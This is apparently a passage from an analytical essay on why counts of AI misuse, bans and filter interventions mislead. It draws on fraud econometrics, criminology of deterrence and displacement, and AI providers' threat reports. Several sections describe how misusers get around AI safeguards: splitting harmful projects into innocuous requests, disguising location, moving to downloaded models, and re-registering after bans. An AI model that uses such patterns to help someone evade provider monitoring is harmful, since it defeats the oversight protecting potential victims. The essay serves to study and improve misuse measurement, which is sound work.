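Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their main evidence is the rising share of riskier accounts, but a share can rise while the total falls. Even a count of studied accounts in each half-year would depend on how many the investigators managed to document.

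The rise in risk could come from better detection, as the researchers partly acknowledge. In the next table, the same imaginary population misuses Claude in both half-years.

| | Misusing Claude in each half-year | In the study, first half | In the study, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9,000 | 270 | 180 |
| Medium risk or higher | 1,000 | 135 | 230 |
| Share at medium risk or higher | 10% | 33% | 56% |

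A change in which accounts the investigators documented could explain the whole rise that Anthropic found only if the chance of a riskier account entering the study, relative to a low-risk one, grew about 2.5-fold. The figure is the same for any true share of riskier accounts, as long as that share stayed constant. A 2.5-fold increase is large, but a team could produce it by building a good detector for one kind of attack.

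The researchers reply that people were also asking for more help with work inside compromised networks. Between the two halves, use of Claude to find valid accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, while use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. But these figures come from the same 832 accounts, so a shift in the sample towards riskier accounts would produce the same pattern. The median of 16 techniques, which didn't change, is better evidence for their claim, because it suggests the records did not simply become more detailed. Some increase in risk is plausible, since the models improved a good deal over the year, but the study can't show how large it was.

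Selection can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. In the study, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If investigators mainly document accounts that show either unusual skill or serious harm, they leave out unskilled people who did little harm, and including those people would have made the correlation stronger. Skill may therefore be a better guide to danger among all misusers than among those Anthropic studied.

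### How 832 accounts became "the banned accounts"

Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives the malware figure as "560 of the 832 accounts we studied, or 67.3%" and explains that the 832 are a subset of the accounts the company banned.

Blockchain News repeats the number 832 but calls these accounts "the banned accounts", and its article shortens the finding to "67 percent banned accounts ai cyberattacks" in its web address. A reader who saw only those words would naturally assume the figure covers all of Anthropic's bans. The article also links "the prevalence of AI-driven cyberattacks" to a surge in cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026, after the study period ended.

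Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. If 67 percent of them had developed malware, that would be about 976,000 malware accounts in six months, whereas the study identified 560 in a year. The true number is probably between the two, but the study can't show where.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* avoids this mistake by quoting the word "subset" and referring to "reviewed accounts". It still repeats the claim that the number of attackers using AI is increasing. The selection problem in that claim is harder to recognise because the claim contains no percentage.

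Anthropic's collections of case studies are even more selective. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes one subscriber, apparently a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic presented this as its most striking surveillance case.

### Separating violations from detection

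Economists who study fraud have long had to work with data that contain only the offenders who got caught. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, gave a name to one way of dealing with this, which is to model the offence and its detection together:

chance of a recorded violation = chance of a violation × chance of detecting it

If tax examiners record evasion on 6 percent of returns, perhaps 12 percent of taxpayers evaded and the examiners caught half of them, or perhaps 60 percent evaded and the examiners caught a tenth. A return with no recorded evasion may be honest, or the examiner may have missed something. If *p* is the chance of a violation and *q* is the chance of detecting one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*).

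To separate *p* from *q*, a researcher needs something that changes detection but not behaviour. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used differences between examiners at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). His data came from special audit programmes covering 1982 and 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 cases in his sample. His model let evasion depend on the taxpayer's circumstances, such as income or owning a business, and detection depend largely on the examiner. If one examiner finds much less evasion than another on comparable returns, the most likely reason is that the first examiner misses more.

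Feinstein estimated that the average examiner detected about half of the evasion, which implied $83.7 billion in unpaid tax for 1987. This is close to the IRS's own estimate of $84.9 billion. The agreement is fairly reassuring because the IRS had used a different method, which relied partly on better-informed examiners rechecking some returns.

Comparing tax examiners gives a much firmer estimate of their relative skill than of how much evasion they all miss. Suppose one examiner finds evasion on 30 percent of returns and another finds it on 15 percent of comparable returns. The second catches half as much as the first, but the true rate of evasion could be 33 percent, if the first catches nine-tenths of it, or 60 percent, if the first catches only half.

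Feinstein converted relative rates to absolute ones by assuming a statistical shape for evasion and detection. In effect, his model used the best examiners in the data as the standard. Their estimated detection rate ranged from about 75 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the version of the model. He advised caution about the absolute rates and suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to calibrate the other examiners' detection rates.

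An AI provider could imitate this design by randomly assigning sessions to different classifiers or review teams. But Feinstein also assumed that examiners never record evasion where there is none. That would be a bad assumption for raw filter flags, most of which can be mistakes when misuse is rare, so the provider would have to use cases that reviewers had confirmed.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

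A sudden rise in scrutiny can also separate how often violations occur from how often they are detected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the United States, collapsed after the scandal over its client Enron broke in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and investors, journalists and short sellers had good reason to check those companies for similar fraud.

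In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because the misconduct had already begun, the unexpected scrutiny could not have affected the companies' decisions to start it.

The calculation assumes that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and the other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 companies in each group had committed fraud. If all 30 come to light among former Andersen clients but only 10 among the others, normal scrutiny detects a third. In general, the detection rate under normal scrutiny is the rate of exposed fraud among the other companies divided by the rate among former Andersen clients.

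| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US financial regulator | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues think the design works best for misconduct that auditors are well placed to find. They pool the 21 exposed frauds with the 168 corrected accounts and estimate that normal scrutiny detects 33 percent of cases (95 percent interval 24 to 45 percent). In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light through a lawsuit. Dividing that figure by 0.33 gives their main estimate, that about 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud each year (interval 7 to 14 percent).

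If the scrutiny missed some fraud at former Andersen clients, the true detection rate is even lower and more fraud stays hidden. The same is true if the Enron scandal made everyone look harder at all companies. About a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their old audit partner to a new firm, which would also weaken the extra scrutiny. For these reasons the researchers call their figure a lower bound on fraud.

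The researchers checked eight indicators of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen had worse clients to begin with. They checked Texas companies separately, because earlier work had found more manipulation of earnings among clients of Andersen's Houston office. They also repeated the comparison for misconduct exposed between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. Regulatory releases and corrected accounts then occurred at similar rates in both groups. The ratio for lawsuits was 0.63, which is statistically compatible with no difference. But there were only 53 cases, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

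The word "fraud" is more of a problem. CFO Brew (2023) reports that Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the researchers use it too loosely. The researchers acknowledge that the lawsuits they studied all ended in settlements, so no court established intent. A nervous new auditor might also insist on correcting accounts that another competent auditor would have accepted. That would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was, so the estimate isn't strictly a lower bound.

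The headline figure also combines different kinds of misconduct. Most of the cases behind the 33 percent detection rate are corrected accounts, but the researchers apply that rate to securities-fraud lawsuits, which had an estimated detection rate of 47 percent. Using 47 percent instead would put fraud at about 7 percent of companies. They prefer the lower rate because auditors have little chance of finding some of the conduct that leads to lawsuits, such as price fixing. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that normal scrutiny detects a quarter of frauds and that one large company in seven was engaged in fraud. Both versions estimate substantial undetected fraud, but the amount depends a lot on the definitions and data.

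### What would be comparable for AI misuse

An equivalent event would suddenly expose one group of an AI provider's customers to much closer scrutiny, for reasons unrelated to how much they misuse the system. The scrutiny would also have to cover requests they had already sent.

Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 is the nearest real case, since it allowed closer monitoring of customers whose requests had previously left no lasting record. But customers knew about the rule before using the new models and could keep using older ones with zero retention. Someone committing fraud through a company's account had an obvious reason to stay on the older models. Fable 5 was also new, so opportunities for misuse changed at the same time as the monitoring.

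An unplanned event might allow a better comparison. Suppose an outside firm screens requests for some of a provider's business customers, then collapses after a scandal about its methods. The provider rechecks those customers' stored requests much more thoroughly than usual and compares the results with its ordinary findings for everyone else. The comparison would be fair only if the firm's customers had been no more likely than others to misuse the model, which would probably be untrue if the firm was known for lax screening.

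The provider could also estimate how many misusing accounts its ordinary enforcement misses by choosing accounts at random and thoroughly reviewing their stored requests without notice. If ordinary enforcement confirms misuse in 2 of every 1,000 accounts and the review finds it in 8, ordinary enforcement catches at most a quarter of misusing accounts, provided the reviewers don't mistake legitimate use for misuse. The estimate would apply only to customers whose requests the provider had kept.

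## Deterrence and displacement to other tools

Even a thorough review of stored requests can find only misuse attempted on that service. Some people never try because they expect the provider to block or catch them (deterrence). Others take the same project to a different tool or method (displacement). Either can lower the provider's intervention count. A low count may therefore mean that few people want to misuse the system, that the filter misses most misuse, or that the filter is so good that few people try.

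Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a chatbot in a given month if it had no filter. Each makes at most one attempt, and the filter never stops legitimate use. If the filter has sensitivity *s*, suppose that a share *s* of the 1,000 people stay away, which leaves:

attempts = 1,000 × (1 − *s*)

The filter catches a share *s* of these attempts, so it intervenes 1,000 × *s* × (1 − *s*) times. The remaining attempts succeed.

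| Sensitivity | Attempts | Interventions | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The filter intervenes 160 times at both 20 and 80 percent sensitivity, but 640 attempts succeed at the lower sensitivity and only 40 at the higher. A provider that raises sensitivity from 20 to 50 percent will report 56 percent more interventions, while one that raises it from 50 to 80 percent will report 36 percent fewer, even though successful misuse falls sharply in both cases.

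The same 160 interventions could come from a service that hardly anyone wants to misuse. If only 200 people would ever try, and nothing deters them, a filter with 80 percent sensitivity stops 160 and lets 40 through. Even a perfect audit couldn't distinguish this service from the one that deters 800 of 1,000 people, because both have 200 attempts. The difference would appear only if the providers switched their filters off, when attempts would rise to 1,000 on the service with deterrence and stay at 200 on the other. A provider can therefore ignore deterrence when measuring its current misuse, but not when deciding whether to loosen its filter.

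### Changing the assumptions

To keep the arithmetic simple, the model assumes that each extra percentage point of sensitivity deters another ten people. The real effect could be much smaller or larger. The next table still has 1,000 potential misusers and changes only how strongly they react.

| If the filter were perfect, or as stated | Interventions at 20% sensitivity | Interventions at 80% sensitivity | Successes at 20% | Successes at 80% |
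|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would stay away | 200 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Half would stay away | 180 | 480 | 720 | 120 |
| Everyone would stay away (the model above) | 160 | 160 | 640 | 40 |
| Attempts fall faster, as 1,000 × (1 − *s*)² | 128 | 32 | 512 | 8 |

If attempts fall linearly as the filter improves, interventions eventually decline only if a perfect filter would deter more than half of potential misusers. With weaker deterrence, a better filter always produces more interventions. Successful misuse falls in every row, while interventions can quadruple, stay the same or drop by three-quarters.

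Retries change the result again. Suppose everyone who isn't deterred keeps trying until they succeed, and each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught. At 80 percent sensitivity, the 200 remaining people are each blocked four times on average before they succeed, so the filter intervenes 800 times. At 20 percent, the 800 remaining people produce 200 interventions. The more sensitive filter now intervenes more often, as it would with no deterrence.

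People also react to the risk they perceive, which may lag well behind the real one. If a provider quietly improves its filter from catching 20 percent of attempts to catching 80 percent, 800 people will still try in the first month, and interventions will jump from 160 to 640. As word spreads and attempts drop to 200, interventions will fall back to 160. Someone who saw only this 75 percent drop might attribute it to declining criminal interest or worry that the filter had stopped working.

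Legitimate users can give up too, as some biologists may have done with Fable 5, and false alarms fall when they leave.

### Separating deterrence from other causes

Criminologists can't observe a crime that somebody decided against, so they look for cases where the risk of getting caught changes in some places but not others. Random assignment is the cleanest way to create such cases, because the places then differ only by chance before the experiment begins.

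In an experiment on London Underground platforms that police had never patrolled, researchers randomly chose 57 of the 115 platforms with the most crime for foot patrols. Officers visited each one for 15 minutes, four times a day, four days a week, for six months. Public calls to the police from the patrolled platforms were 21 percent lower than from the others, and 97 percent of that reduction occurred when no officer was there.

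Officers spent only about four hours a week on each platform, which makes the 97 percent less surprising, but the effect did outlast their visits. An officer can't arrest or interrupt anyone on a platform they have left, so the most likely explanation is that offenders didn't know when the next patrol would come. A count of arrests during the patrols would have missed nearly all of this effect. The study used calls from the public, which also avoids much of the problem that extra officers record extra crime.

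Another approach is to change what people believe about the risk without changing enforcement. Britain's National Crime Agency did this with attack-for-hire websites, which let customers with little technical skill flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and many customers wrongly believe the service is legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google adverts, shown only in the UK, warning people who searched for these services that the attacks were a crime.

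According to the summary in *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), the campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts ended. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and crediting the adverts depends on assuming that British customers mostly attack British targets. Still, something specific to the UK would have to explain why growth stopped only there, and the adverts are a good candidate.

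Case studies of AI misuse can't supply this kind of evidence, because they describe people who did try. An AI provider could produce it fairly easily, though. Suppose it randomly picks 100,000 of its 200,000 new accounts and shows them a prominent notice that it looks for fraud and reports it to the police. It applies the same filter and the same review to everyone. If reviewers confirm fraud in 500 of the accounts without the notice and 400 of those with it, the notice probably deterred about a fifth of the fraudsters. (It may instead have taught some of them to hide better, so the provider should also search samples of unflagged accounts in both groups.)

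The provider still wouldn't know whether the missing 100 had given up on fraud or switched to another chatbot.

### Where misuse can move

*Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five ways offenders adapt when a measure makes a crime harder. All five have plausible equivalents in AI misuse.

| Kind of displacement | What changes | Possible example in AI misuse |
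|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | A fraudster moves to another provider |
| Temporal | The time | A malware author waits for a model with looser filters |
| Target | The victim | A scammer turns to victims whose language the filter handles badly |
| Tactical | The method | A propagandist runs a downloaded model or writes the posts by hand |
| Offence | The type of crime | Someone who can't get help with malware turns to phishing |

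When new criminals take the place of a banned fraud ring, criminologists call it replacement rather than displacement, because the original offenders did not adapt.

In the guide's terms, displacement is "benign" if the new crime does less harm than the old one and "malign" if it does more. It would be benign, for example, if a scammer moved to a model that writes less convincing messages. A malware author who moves from a monitored service to a downloaded model might get worse code, but investigators would lose the chance to spot the project and warn its targets. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

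A safeguard can also reduce crime beyond its intended reach, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far the new risk extends, or decide that the crime now takes too much effort. If fraudsters hear that OpenAI reported someone to the police and become wary of using Claude too, OpenAI's enforcement has reduced misuse at Anthropic. Neither company could identify the cause from its own count of filter interventions.

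### Measuring displacement

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced a simple metric called the weighted displacement quotient. It requires crime counts from before and after an intervention in three areas: the target area (T), a nearby buffer area to which crime might move (D), and a control area that the intervention should not affect (C).

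quotient = (D after ÷ C after − D before ÷ C before) ÷ (T after ÷ C after − T before ÷ C before)

Dividing by the control area's counts removes the general trend in crime. If the measure worked in the target area, the denominator is negative. A positive quotient then means crime also fell in the buffer area, which suggests diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 means some crime moved, but less than the measure prevented, and a quotient below −1 means displacement exceeded the reduction in the target area.

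The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies this to a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, where police combined stricter enforcement with better lighting, fencing and youth work.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 207 | 110 |
| Buffer | 178 | 157 |
| Control | 308 | 318 |

The ratio of crime to that in the control area fell by 0.326 in the target area and by 0.084 in the buffer area. The quotient is about 0.26 (−0.084 ÷ −0.326), so the buffer area's benefit was roughly a quarter of the target area's. The guide gives 0.411, which doesn't follow from its own counts. Altogether, the project was associated with about 131 fewer crimes than the control area's trend would predict.

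*The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* reports that foot patrols in the summer of 2009 prevented 90 violent crimes in the target areas, but violent crime rose by 37 in the streets immediately around them. The net reduction was 53, so counting only the target areas would overstate the benefit by 70 percent.

Displacement on this scale seems to be the exception. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports the results of a review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and identity checks to make crimes harder to commit. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review covers 572 examinations for displacement.

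| Kind | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 of the studies, the reviewers could compare the crime that moved elsewhere with the crime that the measure prevented. When crime did move, usually less moved than was prevented. This is good evidence against the common belief that crime prevention merely moves crime around.

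These findings about crime are weaker evidence about AI. The overall balance between displacement and diffusion comes entirely from the spatial examinations, which mostly covered neighbouring streets. Across the other four kinds of examination, evaluators found displacement 28 percent of the time and diffusion only 17 percent. Switching chatbots doesn't require travelling or learning a strange neighbourhood, so it may be more like a change of method than a change of place, and evaluators looked for changes of method only 49 times.

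Some displacement also goes undetected. The guide warns that offenders may move to areas without data or to crimes that rarely come to light, such as internet fraud. Misuse that moves to a downloaded model happens where there is no data and rarely comes to light.

### Chip cards

Criminals seem to have moved to other kinds of card fraud after British banks replaced the magnetic strip and signature with a chip and a PIN in the mid-2000s. The change made it much harder to use a stolen or copied card in a shop. According to the card industry's figures, losses in British shops fell from about £220 million in 2004 to £100 million in 2008, while losses on purchases by phone, post and internet, where a fraudster needed only the card's details, rose from about £150 million to £330 million. Fraud abroad more than doubled as criminals used copied magnetic strips in countries without chip readers.

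Total card fraud rose from about £500 million to £610 million over those four years. Someone with only the shops' figures would have concluded that card fraud was disappearing.

Some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened without displacement, though, because internet shopping grew quickly during the same years. We also can't tell from the figures whether the same fraudsters moved from shops to websites or new ones started online.

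New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports no evidence of displacement to a range of other crimes. One plausible difference from Britain is that card thieves there could use the same stolen details in a slightly different way, whereas Swedish cheque forgers may have had to learn a different kind of crime.

### Taking down attack-for-hire websites

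Police action against attack-for-hire services is a closer parallel to an AI provider's bans, because the customers were already online and could reach a rival service in minutes. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses used by 48 of the largest services, about half of those operating at the time. In May 2023 it seized 13 more addresses used by 11 services, nine of which it had also targeted in December.

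Vu and colleagues had unusually good data on what followed. They hosted the warning page that visitors to the seized addresses landed on, and they had four separate sources on the number of attacks worldwide, including decoy servers that attackers tried to exploit, alerts from a network security company and the services' own claims.

Of the 48 services in the December operation, 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The new addresses looked much like the old ones but attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. Attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 percent and recovered within about six weeks.

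The researchers suggest that customers may have moved to new services or to other methods of attack. Someone who tracked only visits to the seized services and their replacements would have missed any such move and thought that police had removed most of the demand. Two of the largest services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that services reported, survived both operations.

Even the 20 to 40 percent may overstate the effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sources also recorded a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The May operation had no clear effect on attacks, and all 11 services came back, typically within two days. Vu and colleagues suggest that the December operation may have driven out the less committed operators, so those who remained in May were more determined.

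An earlier operation had a similar result. The FBI seized 15 DDoS-for-hire websites in December 2018. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. They found that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one service soon continued under a new address.

The campaign that began in 2022 may have had a more lasting effect on how people think about the risk. Alongside the seizures, the National Crime Agency set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered, and its staff posted on Hack Forums, a popular site for amateur hackers. Vu and colleagues found posts there from some members who thought arrest was more likely than members had thought five years earlier, and the belief that these services were legal had largely disappeared. But there were only a few such posts, and much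 of the discussion of the agency came in reply to its own messages. People who have quit are also hard to find on a forum.

### Operators who use several AI models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company increasingly finds banned operators who appear to use more than one AI model, but it doesn't give a number. Companies have also become better at sharing information, so they might find more such cases even if operators' habits had stayed the same.

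In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". Anthropic later exposed an operation on Claude, and OpenAI recognised the same actor behind it. The connection became known only because both companies published their findings. This might be displacement, but the actor could also have used both models from the start. To show displacement, an investigator would need evidence that the operators moved because of the ban, or at least that their use of Claude grew after it.

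OpenAI banned the accounts of the Russian operation "Stop News" in 2024, and the operators came back with new ones. They then used ChatGPT to generate far fewer images and more scripts for news-style videos. In the most elaborate cases, they cut a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each piece, apparently for another company's video generator. A French government agency had noticed a drastic fall in AI images from the operation after OpenAI and Meta published reports about it. The timing suggests exposure changed the operators' methods. However, they kept using ChatGPT for text, so they may have added another company's video tool rather than switched to it.

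Banned scammers often try to restart their operations, changing some details to avoid detection. If they return to the same provider, their replacement accounts raise its ban count.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a project that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help with it. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks after the refusal, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and cartoons online, none of which seemed to come from the company's models.

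The campaign had almost no audience. The most popular of its YouTube videos had four views by late November, and the most popular cartoon the investigators found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user's other reports suggest that such failure was normal, so the refusal may not have caused it. The user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments. According to the user, social media companies had also removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

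According to the same user's reports, teams in the user's province had experimented with running DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this. In a separate case from 2025, a group that wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI doesn't know whether the group did so.

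Yet some operators choose the monitored service even when they have alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American technology policy. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so they had to disguise their location to reach it. They could have downloaded a Chinese model and avoided the disguise and the monitoring. OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or they were used to it.

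### Do determined users simply move?

One view is that filters mainly inconvenience honest people, because anyone serious about misuse will switch to another tool. The Takaichi campaign and the quick recovery of attack-for-hire services fit this view. OpenAI's finding about the malware developers the company banned in 2025 also fits, since ChatGPT gave them no capabilities they couldn't have got from public sources. If a tool only saves a criminal some time, losing it will rarely stop the crime.

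The opposing view is that the difficulty of switching tools is often enough to deter misuse. Twenty-three of the 48 attack-for-hire services never came back. The groups that disguised their location to reach ChatGPT evidently preferred it to the free alternatives. People who do switch may need days to set up a new tool, get worse results from it, or lose interest along the way. Even a delay can help if the target uses the time to fix a vulnerability.

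Criminologists would expect some blocked users to give up and others to switch tools, depending on the type of offender. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity, while opportunists are more likely to stop. Both kinds prefer methods they already know. The Center cites a crackdown on street prostitution in London, after which many of the women quit because they had done it only as an easy way to make money.

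Both views can be right about the same filter if they count different things. In the earlier example of a million requests, 35 people each wanted a threatening message, four ran an investment fraud and one wrote malware. If a new filter makes all 35 give up, while the other five move to other tools and carry on as before, the number of people misusing AI falls by 87.5 percent but the number of misuse requests falls by only 0.5 percent. The filter would seem a great success to someone worried about harassment but no improvement to someone worried about fraud.

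The evidence so far suggests that filters deter some misuse and displace some to other tools. Studies of ordinary crime rarely find full displacement, and the takedowns did drive some services out. But changing chatbots takes so little effort that displacement is probably more common in AI misuse than in street crime, especially among people who make a living from misuse.

### When one provider's count falls by 60 percent

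Suppose people make 10,000 misuse attempts a month across all AI tools, with 4,000 at Provider A, 3,000 at Provider B and 3,000 on downloaded models. Provider A's filter catches 50 percent of attempts and Provider B's catches 40 percent. Provider A then starts checking new customers' identities but leaves its filter unchanged.

| | Attempts before | Attempts after | Interventions before | Interventions after |
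|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Provider B | 3,000 | 3,300 | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| Downloaded models | 3,000 | 3,600 | none | none |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,500 | 3,200 | 2,120 |

Provider A can truthfully report that interventions fell by 60 percent, but misuse attempts across all tools fell by only 15 percent. Of the 2,400 attempts that disappeared from Provider A, 900 moved to other tools and 1,500 were never made. Adding the two providers' counts gives a somewhat better estimate, but the combined count still falls by 34 percent, more than twice the real decline, because neither provider can see the 600 attempts that moved to downloaded models.

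If nothing else changed that month, the displacement quotient is 900 ÷ −2,400, or about −0.38. A researcher with data from both providers but none on downloaded models would calculate 300 ÷ −2,400, or about −0.13, and conclude that hardly anyone had moved.

The effect on successful misuse is smaller still, because attempts on downloaded models face no filter. If every attempt that isn't blocked produces an answer, answered attempts fall from 6,800 to 6,380, or by 6 percent. This assumes that an answer from a downloaded model is as useful to a misuser as one from Provider A. If it is half as useful, the total help misusers receive falls by about 14 percent. The quality of the alternatives therefore matters as much as the number of people who move to them.

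Attempts can fall by 60 percent at Provider A and by only 15 percent overall without any displacement. If Provider A had accounted for a quarter of all attempts, its 60 percent fall would have reduced the total by 15 percent even if nobody had moved to another tool. Distinguishing this case from displacement requires knowing Provider A's share of all AI misuse, which Provider A cannot work out from its own logs.

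## Misuse split across requests and accounts

Misuse can be hard to count even when it stays with one provider, because a single project may take hundreds of requests. Task splitting means spreading one harmful project over many requests, sessions, accounts or providers. Some people split tasks to avoid detection, but large projects, such as building a network of fake news sites, take many requests anyway.

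Splitting misuse across requests can defeat a filter that screens each one separately, because each request may look ordinary on its own. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers, ask for price quotes and draft tender documents, which are all routine purchasing tasks. The manager's briefings to a director showed that the purpose was to get European goods to Russian customers despite trade controls.

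Misuse depends on purpose, so the manager's request for a quote was misuse. A reviewer who saw only that request would probably call it legitimate, and might have recorded a false alarm if the filter had flagged it. Reviewing requests one at a time can therefore make both the amount of misuse and the filter's precision look lower than they are.

### From requests to operations

Suppose 100 operations, each a harmful project by one person or group, use a provider's model in one month. Each operation makes 40 requests, and the filter has a 2 percent chance of flagging each request, which is its sensitivity by request. On average, it flags 80 of the 4,000 requests.

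If flags are independent of each other, the chance that the filter misses all 40 requests of an operation is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. It therefore flags at least one request in about 55 of the 100 operations, a sensitivity by operation of about 55 percent. It is true both that the filter misses 98 percent of harmful requests and that it flags most harmful operations. A flag only creates a chance to intervene, though, since somebody still has to look at the request and recognise the project behind it.

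Counting every account that the filter has ever flagged may catch more operations, but it also catches legitimate users who use the model a lot. For example, a legitimate user who makes 400 requests, each with a 0.5 percent chance of a mistaken flag, would be flagged twice on average.

| | Operation with 40 requests | Legitimate user with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag on any one request | 2% | 0.5% |
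| Chance of at least one flag | 55% | 86.5% |
| Chance of at least two flags | 19% | 59% |

The filter is four times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one, but a legitimate user is more likely than an operation to be flagged at least once. If the provider has 1,000 such users alongside the 100 operations, about 920 of the 1,100 have at least one flag, and only 6 percent of those 920 are operations.

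Waiting for a second flag doesn't help in this example. The legitimate user can expect two flags and the operation fewer than one, so requiring more flags excludes operations faster than it excludes heavy legitimate users. Dividing flags by requests would correct for heavy use, but 40 requests are too few to distinguish a 2 percent flag rate from a 0.5 percent rate with much confidence. A legitimate user who made only 40 requests would still have an 18 percent chance of at least one flag, and legitimate users usually far outnumber operations.

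### When flags are not independent

The 55 percent is probably too high because requests from the same project tend to resemble each other. A filter that misses one is likely to miss the next for the same reason.

Suppose the filter flags 10 percent of the requests in 20 of the operations and none in the other 80 operations. It still flags 80 of the 4,000 requests on average, so its sensitivity by request remains 2 percent. But it flags only about 20 of the 100 operations instead of 55. In principle, 80 flags could come from as few as two operations or as many as 80. If a provider publishes only the number of flags, readers can't tell how many operations were flagged.

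Anthropic's threat report describes an extreme case in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. When no single message contains the evidence, sending more messages gives a request-level filter little further chance to find it. If each message had instead had an independent one in 100,000 chance of being flagged, the filter would almost certainly have flagged at least one.

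False alarms cluster too, as Fable 5's did among scientists, so the 86.5 percent is also too high. If 5 percent of legitimate users have a tenth of their requests flagged and everyone else has none, the average is still 0.5 percent per request, but only 5 percent of users who make 400 requests ever get a flag. The provider can check for this clustering by grouping its flags by account. Checking how flags cluster within harmful operations is much harder, because the provider first has to find some operations that the filter missed.

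### Linking accounts

To count operations, investigators have to work out which accounts belong together. The next table gives five cases from Anthropic's threat report.

| Case | Accounts | What the accounts did |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, copying Claude's abilities | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million exchanges across the campaign |
| One person in Bangladesh | 29 | At least 300 invented news stories for a political party |
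| Russian drone developers | 9 | Drone-swarm software on one, ordinary freelance work on the other eight |
| French advertising company | 1 | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites |
| Reseller whose customers included a virus researcher | 1 | Tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers |

If Anthropic banned every account in the table, these cases would add about 5,040 bans, 99 percent of them Alibaba's. The French company would add one, although its network published in about 20 languages and targeted readers on six continents. (Most of its articles drew little response from real readers, so the number of articles isn't a good measure of harm either.)

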